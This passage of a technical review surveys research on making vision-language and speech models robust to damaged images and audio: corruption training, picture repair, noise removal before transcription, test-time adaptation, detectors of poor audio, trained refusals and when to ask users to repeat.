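where ε is random noise and τ is a strength chosen at random between 0 and 0.15. Patches with important detail usually get noise instead of blanking, so some of their content survives. The language model then processes the damaged patches along with the question. Halfway through its layers, a small extra network tries to reconstruct the original numbers, and training penalises mistakes in the reconstruction as well as in the answer. Developers switch off both the damage and the extra network after training, so the model answers as quickly as before.

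Parikh and colleagues tested the result on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, none of which they had applied to the training images. At the highest severity, the method improved scores on all 11 question sets for both models they report in detail. Averaged over the ten sets scored in percentages, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 2.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-VL. Higher accuracy on clean images accounts for 0.9 and 1.8 of those points, respectively.

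The rest of the improvement is a smaller loss of performance on corrupted inputs. LLaVA's average drop shrank by nearly a quarter, from 6.1 points to 4.7, but Qwen's only from about 20 points to 19. Users would hardly notice the gain on heavily blurred TextVQA images, where the method raised Qwen's accuracy from 33.9% to 35.9%, compared with over 80% on clean images.

The method did little harm to performance on clean images. LLaVA improved on 15 of 18 tests and Qwen on 17. The main exception was MME, a test of yes-or-no questions, where both models' scores fell by less than 2%.

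### Repairing the picture

If a photograph is damaged, a model can try to work out what the undamaged one would show. *Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen2.5-VL model to do this in words. The model first names each kind of damage and its strength, such as JPEG compression at 0.44 and darkness at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then describes which details the damage obscures and reasons about what the clean picture would contain before it answers.

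The researchers made 10,000 training examples covering 16 kinds of damage and had GPT-4o write the reasoning. They then rewarded the model for naming the damage correctly and for reasoning at a suitable length. They did not retrain the image encoder, so this method can't bring back detail the encoder has lost.

Some of the same researchers later trained a model to redraw the damaged picture and use both versions to answer questions. In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from BAGEL, a model that can both answer questions about images and generate them. They first trained it on 750,000 pairs of damaged and clean pictures to produce the clean version from the damaged one. They then rewarded it for redrawing pictures that matched the originals in structure and meaning. Finally, they trained it to answer from the damaged and redrawn pictures together.

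The table compares each system with the model it was built from, on images with the heaviest damage tested.

| System and test | Gain on damaged images | From higher clean accuracy | From a smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-R1, MMMB | 0.85 points | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Robust-R1, MMStar | 0.87 | 2.13 | −1.26 |
| Robust-R1, RealWorldQA | 2.61 | 2.49 | 0.12 |
| Robust-U1, MMMB | 4.70 | 2.83 | 1.87 |
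| Robust-U1, MMStar | 4.27 | 1.07 | 3.20 |
| Robust-U1, RealWorldQA | 4.32 | 4.05 | 0.27 |

Describing the damage in words made the model slightly more accurate but no more robust. The Robust-R1 paper claims a markedly smaller drop in accuracy than every baseline, but its own figures don't support this. Redrawing the picture worked better, cutting the drop roughly in half on MMMB and MMStar, though it made little difference on RealWorldQA.

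Robust-U1's main result, a rise from 0.577 to 0.740 on R-Bench, is harder to interpret. About 70% of that gain comes from captions. Caption scores rose from 0.47 to 0.83 even on the most lightly damaged pictures, so the training probably taught the model to write captions that suit the scoring method, in addition to any benefit from repair.

Cleaning up a picture doesn't necessarily make it more useful. The first stage of training brought the redrawn pictures much closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, but raised the R-Bench score only from 0.577 to 0.597. The rewards for structure and meaning then raised it to 0.662, though they changed the pixels little.

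Redrawing did no harm on clean images, where the R-Bench score was 0.782 without it and 0.787 with it. But it was much slower, taking 55.0 seconds per answer compared with 1.8 for a standard model. A version that redraws only when it detects damage took 24.6 seconds and kept about three quarters of the gain over the standard model.

A redrawn picture can also contain false details. Tang and colleagues give the example of an unreadable number plate that becomes sharp but wrong. When the model answered from the redrawn picture alone, 4.1% of its answers were wrong but would have been right with the clean original. That figure includes errors caused by details lost to the damage as well as by invented ones. For a number plate or a medicine label, a visible blur is safer than a convincing false detail, because the user can see that the text is unreliable.

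Neither paper establishes how well its system handles unfamiliar damage. Robust-U1 was trained on ImageNet-C corruptions and on the damage used to train Robust-R1, which closely resembles the damage in the tests. The researchers acknowledge that training on generated damage may limit the system's performance on real photographs.

### Cleaning up the sound

Removing noise from a recording before transcribing it can make modern speech recognisers less accurate. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When De-noising Hurts*, using 500 mock medical consultations in Indian English. They added background noise, steady hiss, or short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, each at three strengths. Four recognisers transcribed every recording with and without MetricGAN+, a widely used noise remover.

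Noise removal increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including the original recordings without added noise. The researchers treated variants such as "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same when calculating the word error rates in the table.

| Recogniser | Background noise at 10 dB | The same, after noise removal | Strongest hiss | The same, after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
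| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 22.5% |

On the original recordings, noise removal raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that the recognisers could already handle noise because of their training recordings, and that the noise remover may delete useful parts of the speech or add distortions absent from those recordings. Its developers trained it to make speech sound better to people, not to make it easier for a recogniser to transcribe.

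The study tested only one noise remover, so its results may not apply to others. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports that another tool, SAM-Audio, also hurt recognition when used before Whisper on Bengali and English speech. Noise removers trained together with a recogniser might do better. Chondhekar and colleagues tested no background noise louder than 10 dB below the speech, so their study doesn't show how noise removal performs in very loud noise.

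A team may be using noise removal without knowing it, because computers and phones often apply it to the microphone signal by default. Comparing transcripts with this setting on and off is an easy test.

### Adjusting the recogniser to each recording

A speech recogniser can also adapt to a recording without the correct transcript. *SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines this adaptation with a simple language model that estimates how probable a sequence of words is.

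For each recording, the system changes the recogniser's parameters slightly to make its output more certain, and repeats this up to 20 times. It keeps only versions whose average confidence is high enough:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log c_{l,t} \ge -0.05$$

L is the number of short time frames in the recording, and c is the probability of the most likely character in frame l after t changes. The threshold corresponds to a typical confidence of about 95%. Among the remaining versions, the system picks the one with the most probable transcript according to the language model. It stops early if three more qualifying versions bring no improvement. The language model then helps choose the final words.

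The second check matters because a recogniser can become more certain of a wrong transcript. The best fixed number of changes was eight for speech with hiss but only one for Spanish-accented speech. Ten changes raised the word error rate (WER) on Spanish-accented speech to 16.5%, compared with 15.4% with the language model alone.

SUTA-LM reduced the average word error rate (WER) of a recogniser trained on audiobooks from 27.9% to 19.9% across 18 sets of noisy, accented or otherwise unfamiliar recordings. Huang and colleagues don't report results for clean audiobooks, but on TED talks, which are mostly clean, WER fell from 13.0% to 11.0%. SUTA-LM requires extra computation for every recording.

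Better recognisers may gain much less. On six sets that Huang and colleagues chose to represent the 18, the strongest recogniser tested, HuBERT-large, improved from 19.4% to 16.2%, but the language model alone brought it to 16.4%. The study tested only recognisers that map sound to characters. Whisper and recognisers built on large language models already use knowledge of likely word sequences, so these results don't show that they would benefit.

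### Knowing when the audio is too poor

None of these remedies can restore a word that the recording no longer contains. A system could instead detect the problem and prompt the speaker to repeat the request. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (Javadi, Dixit and colleagues at Apple, 2026) begins by testing whether an audio-language model can detect the problem by itself. The researchers asked Qwen2-Audio whether its transcript of a damaged recording would be reliable. It usually answered yes, even for recordings it transcribed badly. Giving it one reliable and one unreliable example helped only a little.

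The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the errors. To make training examples, they mixed clean speech with noise or music, sometimes with echo, and searched for the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which the model's WER stayed within a limit τ:

$$s_\tau = \min\{s : \mathrm{WER}(s) \le \tau\}$$

Error limits of 0%, 10% and 30% gave four classes of transcript, from no errors to more than 30%. The SNR at which the model began to fail varied widely between recordings, even with the same type of noise, so a fixed noise limit would not work.

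The classifier averages the output of the model's audio encoder over time, using learned weights, and chooses a class before the model writes any text. It has 0.33 million parameters, compared with the encoder's 637 million. Because it leaves the model unchanged, it does not reduce accuracy on clean recordings, except when it triggers a needless request to repeat.

Javadi and colleagues score it with macro-F1, which combines two measures for each class. Precision, P, is the share of recordings given a label that deserve it. Recall, R, is the share of recordings deserving the label that get it. With four classes,

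$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$$

If the classifier labels 100 recordings as severely damaged, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 40, its precision for that class is 80%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 73%. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, however rare it is.

The classifier's macro-F1 was 81.1% on held-out recordings from the same sources as its training data, and 78.1% with new speech, noise and echoes. The best alternatives reached 70.8% and 66.2%. Using the exact SNR gave only 57.9% and 51.6%. The encoder evidently retains information about sound quality that the language model doesn't use when asked directly.

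The new recordings were still generated mixtures of read speech and noise. The researchers also left out speech that the model transcribed poorly even when it was clean, which could exclude many speakers with accents the model handles badly. Macro-F1 doesn't show how many good requests the system would interrupt, because confusing a perfect transcript with a nearly perfect one lowers the score even if the user wouldn't need to repeat the request in either case.

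### Teaching a model to decline

Mousavi and colleagues developed AnchorPrompt, which changes how the model itself responds. They insert eight lists of numbers between the recording and the question, and train only these lists. During training, the model learns to give the same answer to a damaged recording as it gave to the clean one. If the recording is silent, or the noise has 100 times the energy of the sound, it learns to reply that it can't determine the answer.

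The ranges in the table cover three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Silent recordings answered, before → after | Extremely noisy recordings answered | Clean recordings refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36–73% → 0–0.5% | 20–59% → 4–10% | 3–16% → 0–0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 17–39% → 0–0.1% | 9–28% → 3–8% | 7–13% → 0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% → 0.3–7% | 100% → 5–13% | 0% → 0–0.1% |

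A written instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient worked much less well. It had almost no effect on Audio Flamingo 3. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-Omni answered fewer silent recordings, but its refusal rate on one set of clean recordings rose from 14% to 33%.

On clean recordings, AnchorPrompt raised accuracy in six of nine combinations of model and test and lowered it by at most 1.2 points in the others. On one test, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in noise rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, but its accuracy on clean questions rose by almost as much, partly because it stopped refusing to answer them. Accuracy against planted voices that spoke a wrong answer rose much more, from 29.5% to 68.2%, though AnchorPrompt had been trained on attacks of the same kind.

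With echo, which was absent from training, the accuracy drop was smaller in five of the nine combinations and larger in four. The refusals have not been tested on unfamiliar damage, because the training included both silence and the extreme noise.

The training also teaches the model to answer when up to 80% of a recording is missing, even if the missing part contained the answer. Javadi and colleagues' classifier is better suited to these intermediate cases because it grades the damage, but it predicts transcription errors rather than wrong final answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which method works better.

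### Recognising a bad photograph

There is much less evidence on confidence and refusal for images. The closest example is the version of Robust-U1 that redraws only damaged pictures, but it detects damage rather than likely errors. Such a detector could flag a heavily compressed photograph and miss one with mild glass blur, even though VLM-RobustBench suggests that most models handle heavy compression well and that mild glass blur hurts their performance far more. Bench-C records how confidence changes on damaged images, but not whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

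Researchers could adapt Javadi and colleagues' method by damaging a photograph step by step until a vision-language model's answer becomes wrong, then training a classifier on the image encoder's output. This search relies on more damage causing more errors, but stronger glass blur sometimes did less harm than mild glass blur. Testing every strength would avoid the problem but require more computation.

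Such a classifier would be especially useful to blind people, who may not know that a photograph is blurred or that the label is out of frame. Asking for another photograph would help most if the system also identified the problem, and Robust-R1 learned to name the damage.

### When to ask again

A request to repeat costs the user time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors. Let p be the chance that the system will get the current request wrong, and q the chance that it will still be wrong after asking. If a wrong answer costs c_w and a request to repeat costs c_r, the system should ask when

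$$(p-q)\,c_w > c_r$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to repeat a request, and the second attempt is certain to succeed, the system should ask the speaker to repeat the request whenever the risk of error exceeds 10%. If the speaker is still beside the same loud fan, the risk of error on the second attempt (q) may be almost as high as on the first (p), and asking again helps little. The system should then suggest moving closer or typing the request.

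Even a good detector can interrupt many people needlessly. Suppose an assistant would mishear 5% of 10,000 requests, and its detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would catch 400 errors and ask 475 people to repeat themselves unnecessarily. If repeating a request always worked, the 875 interruptions would be worthwhile as long as a wrong answer was more than about 2.2 times as bad as an interruption. If the assistant misheard only 0.5% of requests, the same detector would catch 40 errors and cause about 500 needless interruptions, and a wrong answer would have to be more than about 13 times as bad as an interruption.

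The best threshold also depends on what the system is about to do. With the four classes that Javadi and colleagues use, an assistant could answer a question about the weather unless it predicts a severely damaged transcript. It could ask for confirmation before making a payment if it predicts even one wrong word.
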